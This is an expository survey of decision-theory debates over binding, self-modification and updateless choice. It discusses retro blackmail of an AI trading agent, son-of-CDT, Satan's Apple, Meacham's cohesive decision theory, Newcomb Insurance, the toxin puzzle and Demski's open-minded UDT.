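A wealthy AI system trades on the stock market. A researcher known for his honesty obtains its source code, which lets him predict its behaviour perfectly. He has written a virus that would crash the market and cost him and the system at least $150 million each. Once released, the virus stays inactive for a day, and the only way to stop it is for the system to send him $100 million within that time. If he releases it, he will send the system his demand and proof of the release. But he is very averse to risk, and will release the virus only if he is quite sure that the system will pay.

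A causal agent that receives the demand pays, because it would lose $100 million by paying and at least $150 million by refusing. The researcher can see this in its code, so he releases the virus. If the code shows that an agent would refuse, he doesn't release the virus, and the agent receives no demand and loses nothing.

An agent that can modify itself before the researcher takes its code will do so. The researcher will then read the modified code, see that it would refuse the demand, and keep the virus to himself. If the agent were otherwise certain to face the demand, it would pay up to $100 million for the chance to modify itself. Here, causal reasoning in advance gives the same answer as comparing whole policies.

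### Retro blackmail

*Retro blackmail* has the same virus, losses and demand, but the researcher bases his prediction on the agent's *original* source code. The agent can modify itself after he acquires that code and before he decides whether to release the virus. He knows this, so his prediction has to account for how the original program would use that opportunity.

A causal agent declines the offered patch, which would make it refuse all demands of this kind. An agent that could be relied on to accept the patch would be safe, because the researcher would see from its original code that it was going to make itself refuse, and would leave it alone.

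Soares and Fallenstein reconstruct the agent's reasoning as follows. The researcher's decision depends on what an instance of the original program would do in his analysis, and the agent does not control that instance. If the instance would accept the patch, the researcher will not release the virus, and the agent does not need the patch. If the instance would decline it, he will release the virus whatever the agent does now, and paying will then cost less than refusing.

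| | Instance would accept the patch | Instance would decline it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent accepts the patch | $0 | $150 million |
| Agent declines the patch | $0 | $100 million |

The patch doesn't reduce the agent's losses in either column, and in one it adds $50 million to them. The same dominance argument leads a causal agent to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Critics give the same reply in both cases, that the instance and the agent run one program and will decide alike, so the only possible losses are $0 if both accept and $100 million if both decline.

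Soares and Fallenstein add that the agent might pay a large sum to avoid the patch, depending on how likely it thinks the instance is to decline. They say the agent could consistently be certain that the instance will decline, and would then pay $49 million. Paying that now and $100 million to the researcher later is still less than the $150 million it would expect to lose with the patch. The agent would end up $149 million poorer, while an agent that accepted the patch in the same situation would have lost nothing.

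The agent would decline even if it had its opportunity before the researcher obtained the code, because he will read the original version, which the agent can no longer change. Whether the change covers a prediction therefore depends on how old the predictor's information is, not on when he reads it, as with the prediction from DNA. Anybody who keeps a copy of any program's original version can use it to create a Newcomblike problem that began in the program's past.

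The example works only if the researcher decides on the basis of the old code alone. If the agent could show him its new code before he decided, accepting the patch would cause him not to blackmail it, and a causal agent would accept. Schelling's house buyer likewise gains from his bet only if the seller sees it. Retro blackmail is therefore a danger to agents that cannot prove how they have changed, or that face someone who will not look at the proof.

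### Whole policies with causal counterfactuals

Soares and Fallenstein show that choosing act by act only partly explains the agent's behaviour here. The updateless version of CDT chooses among policies and refuses to pay in counterfactual blackmail, but it still pays the retro blackmailer. It does so because it evaluates each policy by a causal counterfactual that holds fixed the old code and everything the researcher infers from it.

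According to them, the fully updateless theory combines two ideas, selecting whole policies and using *logical counterfactuals*, and the causal variant has only the first. A fully updateless agent asks what would happen if its decision algorithm gave a different output, and it assumes that every instance of the algorithm would change with it, including instances that somebody ran or analysed in the past. It reasons that if it accepts the patch, so does the instance in the researcher's analysis, and the researcher then has no reason to release the virus.

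Son-of-CDT can therefore be a policy-level agent and still differ from a fully updateless one in what it counts as a result of its rule. Soares and Fallenstein call its optimization target unsatisfactory, but in 2015 they had only two partial attempts at a satisfactory formal account of the logical counterfactuals that the alternative needs. Causal counterfactuals are easier to specify, although they point out that CDT has a related difficulty, since it is not obvious how to represent an agent made of transistors as a single node in a causal model.

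### When the agent might be the prediction

The argument for the cut-off assumes the agent knows it is the real agent and not the instance in somebody's prediction. Cooper and colleagues examine CDT without this assumption. If Omega predicts the agent by simulating it, the simulation has the same experiences as the agent, so the agent cannot tell which it is. If it is the simulation, taking one box causes Omega to put the million in the box.

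Suppose an agent in Newcomb's problem thinks it is equally likely to be the real agent or a simulation, and wants the real agent to have as much money as possible. One-boxing gains the real agent $1,000,000 if the agent choosing is the simulation and loses $1,000 if it is the real one. On average, one-boxing is better by $499,500. The agent reaches this answer after any scan has taken place, using only causal reasoning and without having modified itself.

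The same treatment applies to less accurate predictors. Cooper and colleagues model a predictor with 75% accuracy as tossing a coin. On heads it fills the box at random, and on tails it simulates the agent and fills the box only if the simulation takes one box. The agent's probability of being the simulation is either 1/4 or 1/3, depending on a disputed question about how to count copies. One-boxing is better by $249,250 if the probability is 1/4 and by about $332,667 if it is 1/3, so the dispute does not affect the choice.

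The same reasoning could protect an agent from retro blackmail. Suppose the agent assigns probability s to being the instance in the researcher's analysis, and is sure that if it is the real agent, the virus is on its way. Accepting the patch saves the real agent $100 million with probability s and costs it $50 million with probability 1 − s. A causal agent would accept if s is greater than 1/3.

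This possibility weakens the claim that a causal agent *must* become son-of-CDT but does not refute it, because a researcher may be able to work out what a program will do without running anything that could wonder whether it is real. Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent should perhaps identify with a prediction even then, because the prediction matches its behaviour, but that is a further philosophical commitment. They also prove only that, under certain conditions, the best *ex ante* policies are among those that a causal agent with suitable beliefs can settle on, so it could still settle on a worse one. And when small changes in the agent's policy abruptly change the other party's behaviour, sometimes no reasonable beliefs of this kind make CDT compatible with the best policy. This might happen with a blackmailer who acts only above a certain level of confidence.

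### Would it build a fully updateless successor instead?

A simpler objection to the cut-off is that a causal agent cares about results, so it should build a fully updateless successor if that successor would earn more money than son-of-CDT. The agent doesn't have to agree with the successor's reasoning, just as an employer doesn't have to agree with how a profitable trader thinks.

Suppose that at 7am a causal agent can hand its affairs to any of three successors. It expects one Newcomb problem with a 99% accurate predictor, which either scanned it at 6am or will scan the successor at 8am. Let q be the agent's probability at 7am that a scan at 6am led the predictor to provide the million. The agent values the successors as follows.

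| Successor | Scan at 8am | Scan at 6am |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary causal agent | $11,000 | q × $1,000,000 + $1,000 |
| Son-of-CDT | $990,000 | q × $1,000,000 + $1,000 |
| Fully updateless agent | $990,000 | q × $1,000,000 |

Son-of-CDT is at least as good as each alternative in both columns, so the agent builds it. The objector would instead put $11,000, $11,000 and $990,000 in the last column, because a predictor that scanned the agent at 6am could foresee which successor it would build. An outside observer who watched many such agents would find these figures about right.

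But the agent cannot use them, because it would have to let the result of the 6am scan vary with a decision it makes at 7am. CDT holds that result fixed when it compares successors, just as it does when it compares boxes. An agent that calculated as the objector does would already take one box and would not need a successor. The appeal to results therefore does not settle the matter, because the two sides disagree about what results from building each successor.

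The objection holds in a different situation, where the handover leads Omega to examine the new agent and revise what is in the box. Building an updateless successor then causes the million to be there. But this examination takes place after 7am, so son-of-CDT would also take one box.

The agent might also choose the updateless successor because it cannot build exactly what it wants. Son-of-CDT is an updateless agent with an exception for old information, and the agent may be unable to write that exception. Suppose it can only stay as it is or become fully updateless. The change gains $979,000 if the scan is still to come and loses $1,000 if it has already taken place, so a causal agent would make the change if it thought the chance of a later scan was above 1 in 980. Even an agent that could write the exception would not do so if the work cost more than the exception was worth, which is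 at most $1,000 here. The prediction of a sharp cut-off therefore depends on fine control over the successor's code and on how much the exception is worth, which could be $50 million in retro blackmail.

A dispute about bargaining shows how much the outcome can depend on what others know about the successor's past. In the *ultimatum game*, one player proposes a division of $10, and the other either accepts it or rejects it, leaving both with nothing. Arbital claims that an LDT agent playing a causal agent will get $9 in either role if each knows the other's code. As the proposer, the LDT agent offers $1, which the causal agent accepts. As the responder, it rejects anything below $9, so the causal agent offers $9.

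Yudkowsky argued that building a successor would not help the causal agent escape this position. The LDT player can work out what the causal agent would build and decide to hold out against it. The causal agent sees no way for its choice of successor to influence that decision, so it builds one that gives in. Critics replied that the LDT player would need to know where the successor came from. If the successor hid its origin or left the LDT player unsure of it, it could refuse low offers, and the LDT player might treat it like any other agent that refuses them. By its own reasoning, the causal agent should be willing to give something up for this concealment, provided that the LDT player had not already drawn its conclusions from the original code.

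## The view that wanting to bind oneself does not show how to act

A causal theorist can accept every prediction about how a causal agent would rewrite itself and still see no reason to stop deciding case by case. In the Newcomb case with a scan on Tuesday, the agent chooses among commitments on Monday and between boxes on Wednesday. The options and their effects differ on the two days, so the theorist can consistently favor committing to one box on Monday and, if the agent made no commitment, taking both boxes on Wednesday.

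Yudkowsky and Soares attribute this view to Joyce and Burgess. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, cites Joyce, among others, for causal decision theorists' usual reply to the wealth of one-boxers: the predictor rewards people for being disposed to choose irrationally, and the reward does not make their choice rational. Burgess (2012), in *Newcomb's problem and its conditional evidence*, makes the narrower claim that a person can have a reason to intend an act without having a reason to do it. A sincere intention to take one box can affect the predictor's scan, but the act itself comes too late to do so.

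Causal theorists add that a reason to change oneself can be poor evidence about how to reason. Suppose an eccentric scanned people's minds and paid a million dollars to anyone who sincerely believed that seven is an even number. Anyone who could make herself believe this would have a good reason to do so, even though the belief is false. If the payment is large enough, an agent can have a reason to change herself in almost any way. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that Newcomb's predictor, unlike the eccentric, is fair.

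The philosopher William MacAskill treats the right act and the right disposition as separate questions. Under a "global" causal theory, which evaluates both by their effects, betraying one's twin in the prisoner's dilemma can be the right act even though the right sort of person to be is one who stays silent. Barnett, in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, makes a related distinction between the theory that describes ideal rationality and the best theory to program into an AI system. A theory of ideal rationality must cover even problems that the system will never meet, which a programmer may ignore. Barnett still defends a policy-based theory as an account of rationality, so separating the two questions does not require favoring case-by-case choice on either.

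### Satan's Apple

Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, defend the unbound agent with a case in which her reasoning leads to a bad outcome for her. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time, faster and faster, so that he finishes in a finite time. Eve likes apple, but if she takes infinitely many pieces, she will be expelled from the Garden of Eden. In Meacham's version, the first piece is worth 1/2 to her, the second 1/4, the third 1/8 and so on, and expulsion is worth −10.

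If Eve takes the first n pieces and then stops, she gets 1 − 1/2ⁿ, which is about 0.999 after ten pieces. If she takes every piece, she gets 1 − 10 = −9, which is worse than the 0 she would get by refusing them all.

Suppose Eve is sure that what she does with one piece won't influence what she does with any other. When Satan offers her the first piece, she will lose the Garden if she is going to take infinitely many of the others and keep it if she is going to take only finitely many, whether or not she takes this one. Either way, the piece is worth an extra 1/2, so she takes it. The same reasoning applies to every later piece, so she takes them all and ends with −9, as she could have foreseen.

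Arntzenius and colleagues point out that the argument fails if Eve chooses all her pieces at once. Each piece is worth taking whatever else she takes, but with infinitely many pieces it doesn't follow that she should take them all. No set is best, because she can improve any finite set by adding a piece, but many sets are good. Eve is in the same position if Satan offers the pieces in sequence and she can bind herself at the start, for example to taking only the first million.

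If Eve can't influence her later choices, a plan to stop after a million pieces doesn't help her. She will be free to reconsider when the next piece arrives, and by her reasoning then, taking it will be better than refusing. Arntzenius and colleagues accept that such an Eve is rationally required to lose the Garden.

To make this easier to accept, Arntzenius and colleagues hand Eve's decisions to an infinite line of advisers in separate cubicles. Each decides about one piece and cares only about Eve. Adviser 37 can't affect what the others do, and whatever they choose, Eve is better off if he tells her to take piece 37. No adviser has made a mistake, yet Eve loses the Garden because of their combined advice. An evidential theorist might tell adviser 37 to say no to piece 37 if he thinks the others reason as he does, since his refusal would be evidence that they refuse too. Arntzenius and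 colleagues are causal theorists and reject that recommendation, as they would in the prisoner's dilemma between twins.

In their view, agents like Eve suffer "not for their irrationality, but for their inability to self bind". They also reject the suggestion that each choice was rational but the sequence was not. Eve faces only one decision at a time, so a rule about whole sequences could not affect any of her choices unless it also gave her a reason to refuse a particular piece.

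They do allow that Eve's reasoning changes if her choices influence one another. If taking the first piece would cause her to take all the rest, and refusing it would cause her to refuse them all, she should refuse it. But the influence has to be extremely reliable. If she had even a one-in-ten-million chance of taking each later piece, independent of the others, she would almost certainly take infinitely many.

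In a similar case, a stranger will toss a coin until it lands tails, and he offers an endless list of bets on when that will happen. The first wins $3 if tails comes on toss 1 and loses $1 if tails never comes. The second loses $4 if tails comes on toss 1 and wins $9 if it comes on toss 2. The third loses $10 on toss 2 and wins $21 on toss 3, and so on. Every bet is favourable. The second, for instance, has an expected value of −$4 × 1/2 + $9 × 1/4 = $0.25. But anyone who takes them all loses $1 whenever tails comes, because $3 − $4 = −$1, $9 − $10 = −$1, and so on. *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* describes agents in such cases as open to exploitation although their preferences have no obvious defect.

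### What else the defence would excuse

Meacham generalises this defence. Under his *Binding Principle*, a counterintuitive result doesn't count against a decision theory if the theory has that result only for agents who can't bind themselves. He reports that Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne confirmed this reading of their position. By "binding" he means having the extra option, at each point, of selecting any complete strategy and going straight to the outcome it would have produced. Willpower alone would not be enough, because an agent who always follows CDT would use her willpower only to carry out plans that CDT already recommends.

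He then applies the principle to other disputes and finds that in one of them it helps evidential theorists, which its defenders, who are causal theorists, would not want. One-boxers leave Newcomb's problem richer than two-boxers, and evidential theorists take this as a point in their favour. Causal theorists have answered with cases where evidential theorists do badly, including transparent Newcomb, where evidential theorists also take both boxes, and a case from Arntzenius himself.

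In Arntzenius's case, the Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each of ten baseball games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether she will win it. An evidential agent bets on the Red Sox whatever she hears, because a winning bet on them pays $2 instead of $1 and a losing bet loses $1 instead of $2. She can expect to lose $7 over the ten games. A causal agent treats the prediction as irrelevant to the games, bets on the Yankees every time and can expect to gain $7.

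An evidential agent who can bind herself before the predictor speaks will commit to betting on the Yankees, and to leaving the $1,000 in transparent Newcomb. By the Binding Principle, neither case counts against EDT. But being able to bind herself doesn't help a causal agent if Newcomb's predictor made his prediction before she was born, so the fact that she ends up poorer in that case still counts against CDT.

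| Case | Agent's theory | Without binding | With binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satan's Apple | CDT or EDT | −9 | just under 1 |
| Transparent Newcomb, near-perfect predictor | EDT | about $1,000 | about $1,000,000 |
| Ten baseball bets | EDT | −$7 | +$7 |
| Newcomb, prediction made before birth | CDT | about $1,000 | about $1,000 |

The Binding Principle helps causal theorists in other cases too. In *Death in Damascus*, a man can go to Damascus or Aleppo, and he will die if he is in the city where Death has predicted he will be. As soon as he settles on one city, he has reason to think that Death is waiting there and to prefer the other. In a longer version by the philosopher Reed Richter, the man starts halfway between the two, an hour's walk from each, with five hours until nightfall, when jackals will eat him if he is still in the desert. A causal agent takes some steps towards one city,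 becomes more confident that Death is there, and turns back. He keeps doing this until he has just enough time to reach the nearer city. He spends four extra hours in the desert, although he could have predicted that he would. If he could bind himself to a city at the start, he would walk straight there. The principle would also imply that CDT is not at fault for failing to recommend its own use in cases like Satan's Apple.

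Meacham rejects the principle in the end. He compares it to defending CDT in Death in Damascus by saying that the man would be fine if he could toss a coin that Death couldn't foresee. The man would be glad to have such a coin, since it would give him a 50% chance of survival, but how well CDT works with the coin doesn't answer the complaint about how it works without one. Similarly, telling Eve that she would have kept the Garden if she could have bound herself only tells her that she would have done better in a different situation.

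He does accept a weaker excuse. If *no* decision rule could save an agent who can't bind herself, then a theory is not at fault for failing to save her. To show that this excuse does not apply, he constructs a rule that could save her.

### Acting on the plan one would have chosen

Meacham calls his rule *cohesive decision theory*. Under it, an agent should now do what she would earlier have bound herself to do, whether or not she had the power to bind herself. A *comprehensive strategy* CS gives an act for every decision problem the agent might face, where a problem consists of her beliefs, her utilities and her available acts at the time. Its value is

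CoEU(CS) = sum over all possible worlds w of ic(w : CS) × iu(w).

Here iu(w) is the utility the agent initially gave to world w, and ic(w : CS) is the initial probability of w on the supposition that she follows the strategy. The supposition can be causal or evidential, so the theory has two versions. The agent finds a strategy with the highest value and performs the act it specifies for her present problem.

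This is a form of policy-level choice, so a borrower who follows it repays the bank even if she made no plan, and had never thought about banks, before she got the loan.

Several people objected to Meacham that an agent should do what seems reasonable by her present beliefs, not her initial ones. He answers that her present beliefs do matter, because the strategy prescribes different acts for different beliefs. She uses her initial beliefs only to rank strategies. If the critics mean that the reasonable act is the one that maximises expected utility by her present beliefs, they are assuming the theory in dispute.

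He is less sure what "initial" should mean. Giving special weight to the first beliefs a person happened to have would be arbitrary. He prefers the probabilities she ought to have with no evidence, but philosophers disagree about whether there is one correct set. In the causal version, a strategy also cannot influence a prediction made before the agent existed, so she would still take both boxes in that case, as son-of-CDT does with old scans.

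Meacham admits that cohesive decision theory also has unattractive results. For example, an alcoholic might enjoy her local bar but expect to start drinking if she goes. Her best strategy is to go and not drink, so under the theory she should go, even though she thinks she will probably drink. An ordinary causal or evidential agent would take that into account and stay home.

The rule is also of limited help to Eve, because it permits her to stop taking pieces of the apple but does not require her to. No strategy for the apple is best, so Meacham lets her use any that is good enough, such as stopping after some large number of pieces. But every piece she takes belongs to some acceptable strategy that stops later, so she could take them all without breaking the rule at any step. To require her to stop, a theorist would have to make her choice depend on a plan she had already adopted.

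Arntzenius and colleagues could also argue that the rule saves Eve only if she makes a mistake. When she refuses the next piece, she gives up something she wants and, by her own beliefs at that moment, gains nothing. A person who evaluates decisions one at a time will count that as a mistake, however well the whole sequence turns out.

### What a bound agent decides

In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz defends the causal side by arguing that a bound agent who takes one box doesn't decide to take it. By binding herself on Monday, she turned her Wednesday self into an automaton that carries out a plan. Rational agents may therefore end up taking one box, but this doesn't show that anyone could rationally decide to take only one when free to take both.

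Schwarz is somewhat sympathetic to the idea that an ideally rational agent would need the capacity to bind herself. Arntzenius and colleagues, by contrast, deny that lacking this capacity is a failure of rationality. Meacham's comparison with the coin does not persuade Schwarz, because he has argued elsewhere that ideally rational agents also need a capacity to randomise.

Schwarz grants that an agent who knows that Newcomb's problem is coming should bind herself to one-boxing. He doubts the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn's suggestion that people should do so even without any sign that they will ever face the problem. To show why, he describes *Newcomb's Revenge*, in which the boxes look the same but a demon has put the million in the opaque box only if she detected that the agent would take *both* boxes in the ordinary Newcomb problem. Everybody should take both boxes here. Someone disposed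 to two-box in the ordinary problem will then get $1,001,000, and someone disposed to one-box in it will get $1,000.

If both predictors are perfect, a disposition to one-box gains $999,000 in Newcomb's problem and loses $1,000,000 in the Revenge case. It gains money on average only if the agent is slightly more likely to meet Newcomb's predictor than the demon, and Schwarz sees no general reason to expect that. One of his readers objected that everyday life is full of situations like Newcomb's, since people trust those they judge trustworthy and few people reward those they judge untrustworthy. Schwarz replied that real people also care about integrity, reputation and one another, so everyday cooperation may not be a Newcomblike problem once all their preferences are counted.

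Some defenders of functional decision theory would call the Revenge case unfair, because the payoff depends on what the agent would do in a problem she may never face. But counterfactual mugging has the same feature, so anyone who uses it to support policy-level choice can't dismiss Schwarz's demon for this reason. A better answer is that a policy-level agent would include the demon in her calculation, as she would No-mega. If she thought the demon more likely than Newcomb's predictor, she would bind herself to taking both boxes. The Revenge case is therefore a good objection to a fixed habit of one-boxing but a much weaker one to choosing by policy.

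### Why a good plan may be impossible to follow

Schwarz also defends the gap between planning and acting in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, a commentary on Arif Ahmed's book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*. In Ahmed's example, *Newcomb Insurance*, the agent first faces a Newcomb problem in which the transparent box is empty and the opaque box holds $100 if a very reliable predictor foresaw one-boxing. Then, before she sees what was in the opaque box, she must bet on whether the prediction was right. Betting that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and betting that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25.

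| Plan | Predicted one-boxing | Predicted two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet "right" | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet "wrong" | $75 | $75 |
| Both boxes, bet "right" | $25 | $25 |
| Both boxes, bet "wrong" | $175 | −$25 |

A causal agent who compares whole plans holds the prediction fixed. Whatever the prediction was, one-boxing and betting "right" is worse than two-boxing and betting "wrong", and two-boxing and betting "right" is worse than one-boxing and betting "wrong". So she should never plan to bet "right". But once she has chosen her boxes, she is almost certain that the predictor foresaw her choice, so she bets "right". She can foresee that she will do this, and her preferences don't change between the two steps.

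In Newcomb Insurance, a causal agent carries out a sequence of acts when she knows that another sequence would make her better off. Ahmed argues that this undermines the simplest case for two-boxing, which is that an agent shouldn't choose an act when she knows that another act would make her better off. Schwarz replies that this principle is plausible only for what the agent controls. At the first step she controls only her choice of boxes, and she should treat her later bet like another person's act. Likewise, two prisoners who each betray the other have both done as well as they could, although a different pair of acts would have been better for both. In Schwarz's preferred version of CDT, the agent takes one box, then bets "right", and expects to get $125.

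Newcomb Insurance separates the two sides less than it seems to, because the agent compares her plans after the prediction. If she could bind herself beforehand, she would commit to one-boxing and betting "right", because that plan would lead the predictor to fill the box. She would then perform the same two acts that Schwarz recommends to an unbound agent. His argument shows that a causal agent need not defer to a plan just because it covers more of her acts, but it leaves open whether she could use a plan made early enough to influence the predictor.

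### Keeping to a plan without a device

In the *resolute choice* tradition, associated with the philosophers Edward McClennen and David Gauthier, an agent can keep to a plan without a binding device. A resolute agent adopts the best plan and then carries it out because she adopted it. If Eve resolves to stop after a million pieces, her resolution gives her a reason to refuse the next one. McClennen and Gauthier can therefore require her to stop if she made the plan, whereas Meacham's rule only permits it.

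The philosopher Gregory Kavka's *toxin puzzle*, from 1983, shows how resolution differs from binding. A billionaire offers a million dollars to anyone who, at midnight tonight, intends to drink a vial of toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin causes a day of painful illness but no lasting harm. The billionaire will pay in the morning, before it is time to drink, and won't ask for the money back from anyone who changes her mind. Suppose the agent values the money at 100 and the illness at -10. She would get 100 if she intended to drink and then didn't, 90 if she intended to and did, and 0 if she did neither.

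Kavka thought a rational agent couldn't win the money. She knows that by the afternoon she will have no reason to drink, so she knows she won't, and she can't intend to do something she knows she won't do. She therefore gets 0. Gauthier disagreed. In his view, the rational act tomorrow is the best one compatible with the commitment she made, and if she sincerely committed to drinking, not drinking is incompatible with it. She can therefore form the intention, and she gets 90.

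An agent with a binding device would get the same 90 for a different reason. Suppose that before midnight she signs a contract to forfeit two million dollars unless she drinks. In the afternoon, drinking is better than paying the penalty, so case-by-case reasoning leads her to drink, and she has no trouble intending it the night before. The resolute agent drinks even though she would lose nothing by pouring the toxin away. Burgess uses the puzzle to argue the opposite, that she has a reason to intend to drink but no reason to drink.

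Verbeek (2007), in *Rational Self-Commitment*, asks what a decision adds if it isn't a commitment device. He imagines Ulysses as an office worker who plans to go straight home but expects that, when he passes his favourite bar, he will prefer to join his friends there. The political theorist Jon Elster would tell him to take another road, because he can rely only on a change in his options. Scott Shapiro argues that a genuine decision to go home already removes the option of entering the bar. Verbeek objects that on Shapiro's account nobody could make a genuine decision and then irrationally fail to keep it, although people often do. Ulysses can still enter the bar after deciding to go home, so an account of his decision needs to explain why he shouldn't.

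Verbeek's explanation draws on Michael Bratman's theory of planning. People have limited time and often judge badly at the last minute, so they settle some questions in advance and don't reopen them unless they learn something new. So people can have reasons for making a plan beyond their reasons for the act it prescribes. Ulysses has reason to trust his judgement at the office more than his judgement outside the bar, so it is rational for him to decide early and keep to the decision.

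This supports resolution in many ordinary cases, but it is hard to extend to Newcomb's problem or the toxin. On Monday the agent can already work out exactly how she will reason on Wednesday, and she expects no error in that reasoning, so she has no reason to trust her earlier judgement more. Hoefer, Viger and Viger (2019), in *The philosopher's paradox*, try to solve this problem by denying that a decision is over once the agent has made up her mind. They compare a decision to a golf swing, which needs a follow-through after the ball has left the tee. On their view, a rational person's states of mind must fit together over time, and this links her choice of boxes to the states the predictor relied on. A causal theorist can answer that the link explains why the predictor is accurate but doesn't give the agent a reason to leave $1,000 behind.

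The two camps disagree less about what agents should do beforehand. Arntzenius and colleagues count the ability to make a plan and then follow it *unreflectively* as a form of binding, and they approve of it. They would not object if Eve stopped after a million pieces because she had made herself stop thinking about whether to take another. McClennen and Gauthier make the stronger claim that she could reconsider, see that the next piece would do her no harm, and still be rational to refuse it.

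### Testing the procedure in the whole problem

Some updateless theorists object to how causal theorists separate the right act from the right disposition. A causal theorist describes the agent's beliefs and options at one moment and looks for the best advice to give her then. Someone designing an agent would instead test its decision procedure on the whole problem. Here, a *decision procedure* is a function from beliefs and options to an act. A *decision problem* is a function from a procedure to a complete history of what happens, which may depend partly on chance.

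The problem can use the procedure more than once. In transparent Newcomb, the predictor works out what the procedure would return for an agent who sees the million, and the agent later uses the same procedure to choose. A procedure that has the agent leave the $1,000 when she sees the million therefore does far better on average than one that has her take both boxes, just as the matching policy does. The designer never has to work out the best act for an agent who is already facing a full box, because the procedure helps to determine how often agents face one.

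This approach can also rule out unfair tests. Suppose a gene causes both smoking and cancer, and smoking itself is harmless. In the general population, smokers are more likely to have the gene. But if every causal agent smokes, whether or not she has the gene, then her smoking is no evidence about her own genes, and the general statistics don't apply to her. A critic who assumes she believes those statistics about herself has described a situation she can't be in. The proposed remedy is to require *calibration*, which means that the probabilities supplied to the decision procedure must match how often the outcomes occur when agents use it.

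It is debatable how strictly to apply this requirement. A lenient version lets the predictor imagine an agent who is certain that she sees a million dollars, even if the box will turn out to be empty. Updateless choice does best under this version. A stricter version requires the agent's beliefs to be accurate even when she is imaginary, so an agent who seems to see the million must assign some probability to being imaginary. She is then in the position that Cooper and colleagues describe, and sometimes has a reason to take one box while still deciding case by case.

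A causal theorist can accept all these calculations. She already agrees that anyone choosing a procedure in advance should choose one that leaves the $1,000 behind, but she denies that an agent standing before the full box is choosing a procedure. Updateless theorists reply that a series of decisions is the work of one agent because the decisions mostly serve common purposes, as an animal's organs do. Advice that leads an agent to undo on Wednesday what she wanted on Monday makes her decisions work against each other. But this argument depends on what the agent cares about. If she wants money only in the world she turns out to be in, then refusing to pay Omega after heads serves her purposes well.

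Updateless choice also requires more from the designer. An evidential agent needs only its current beliefs, and a causal agent needs those plus an account of causes. An updateless agent needs a prior as well, which the decision problem does not supply. The designer has to choose the prior, including how much mathematics the agent should know before it ranks its policies.

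## The view that an agent should not bind itself to a whole policy too early

In the general argument for self-modification, an agent commits at the first opportunity to what she will do in every situation she might face. Some researchers sympathetic to policy-level choice doubt that a well-informed agent would commit so early, because that is when she knows least about which policy is best.

Waiting also has a drawback, because a causal agent that rewrites itself at 9am instead of 7am will go on treating any scan between those times as fixed. Suppose ten predictors will scan an agent during the day, four of them between 7am and 9am. Each responds to the policy it finds, and a good policy gains the agent $100 while a bad one loses it $100. At 7am the agent has a 60% chance of picking the good policy, and by 9am it will know enough to raise that to 90%. If it commits at 7am, it expects 10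 × ($60 − $40) = $200. If it waits, it expects 6 × ($90 − $10) = $480 from the remaining six. But if eight of the ten predictors come before 9am, waiting is worth only $160, and the agent should commit at 7am.

She would do better still with a commitment she can revise at 9am, which is worth 4 × $20 + 6 × $80 = $560 in the first case. This works only if the early predictors accept it, and they may not if they care about what she will do in the afternoon and can see that she may change her mind.

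### What a policy can learn from evidence

An agent who commits early can still use what she learns later, because a policy can assign different acts to different evidence. Demski and colleagues show this with a variant of counterfactual mugging. In the standard game, Omega tosses a coin and asks the agent for $10 on heads. On tails, it pays her $100 if she would have paid on heads. In the variant, the coin may be biased, with every bias equally likely, and Omega lets the agent watch some practice tosses before the official one.

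In Version A, if the official toss lands tails, Omega considers what she would have done on heads after the practice tosses she actually saw. Let p be the probability of heads given those tosses. A policy of paying after that evidence is worth

(1 − p) × $100 − p × $10 = $100 − $110p,

which is positive only if p is below 10/11. She should therefore pay if p is below 10/11 and refuse if it is above. Since every bias was equally likely at the start, seeing h heads in n practice tosses makes p equal to (h + 1)/(n + 2). After 12 heads in 20 tosses, p is 13/22 and paying is worth $35. After nine heads in nine tosses, p is exactly 10/11 and she is indifferent. After ten in ten, p is 11/12, paying is worth about −$0.83, and she refuses.

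In Version B, Omega ignores which practice tosses she saw. On tails it pays her $100 with a probability equal to her overall chance of paying, averaged over all the evidence she might have seen before a toss of heads. Call that chance s. Before any tosses, heads and tails are equally likely, so a policy is worth

½ × s × $100 − ½ × s × $10 = $45s.

This is largest when s = 1, so she should pay no matter how the practice tosses land. She should pay even after watching ten heads in a row, because refusing then would lower s, which would reduce Omega's payment on tails after every other sequence of practice tosses.

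Demski and colleagues conclude that an agent should use a piece of information exactly when Omega uses it to work out what she would have done. When her act after one observation has almost no effect on what happens after the others, as with the fruit grower's forecasts, a policy-level agent can decide case by case.

So far, committing early does not conflict with learning. But the agent in Version A could list every run of tosses in advance, and her prior was correct about what each run would mean.

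### Beliefs formed before thinking

A reasoner with limited computing power has no such prior. It may know the definition of π and still be unsure of the trillionth digit because it has not had time to calculate it. Demski and colleagues call this *computational uncertainty*. They start from *logical induction*, a formal method that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it computes. Its earliest probabilities can be almost anything, so the policy that looks best according to them is close to arbitrary. An agent that bound itself at that stage would be stuck with a policy it chose before doing much computation.

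It would help if the agent could treat the results of its own thinking as observations, like the tosses in Version A, but it is hard to say what those observations are. Thinking changes an agent's beliefs in ways that no list of new facts captures, so Demski and colleagues suggest that a policy should assign an act to each complete state of belief. However, a statement describing one such state is far longer than any statement to which the agent has yet given a probability, so the agent cannot weigh the possible states against one another. Demski and colleagues describe an unpublished proposal by Sam Eisenstat for handling such long statements, and say that several other problems remain.

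More time to think does not help an agent who keeps ranking policies by her original prior. In *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, Demski (2024) imagines that Omega tosses a coin once and comes back every week. The coin has landed against the agent, so Omega asks her for $100 each week. If it had landed the other way, Omega would have paid her $10,000 for each week it predicted she would pay. Under her prior, always paying has an expected value of $4,950 a week, so an updateless agent keeps paying forever because of one toss. Demski suspects that many readers would feel foolish by the hundredth week. He then replaces the coin with a digit of π, so the agent gives up money for the sake of a mathematically impossible world.

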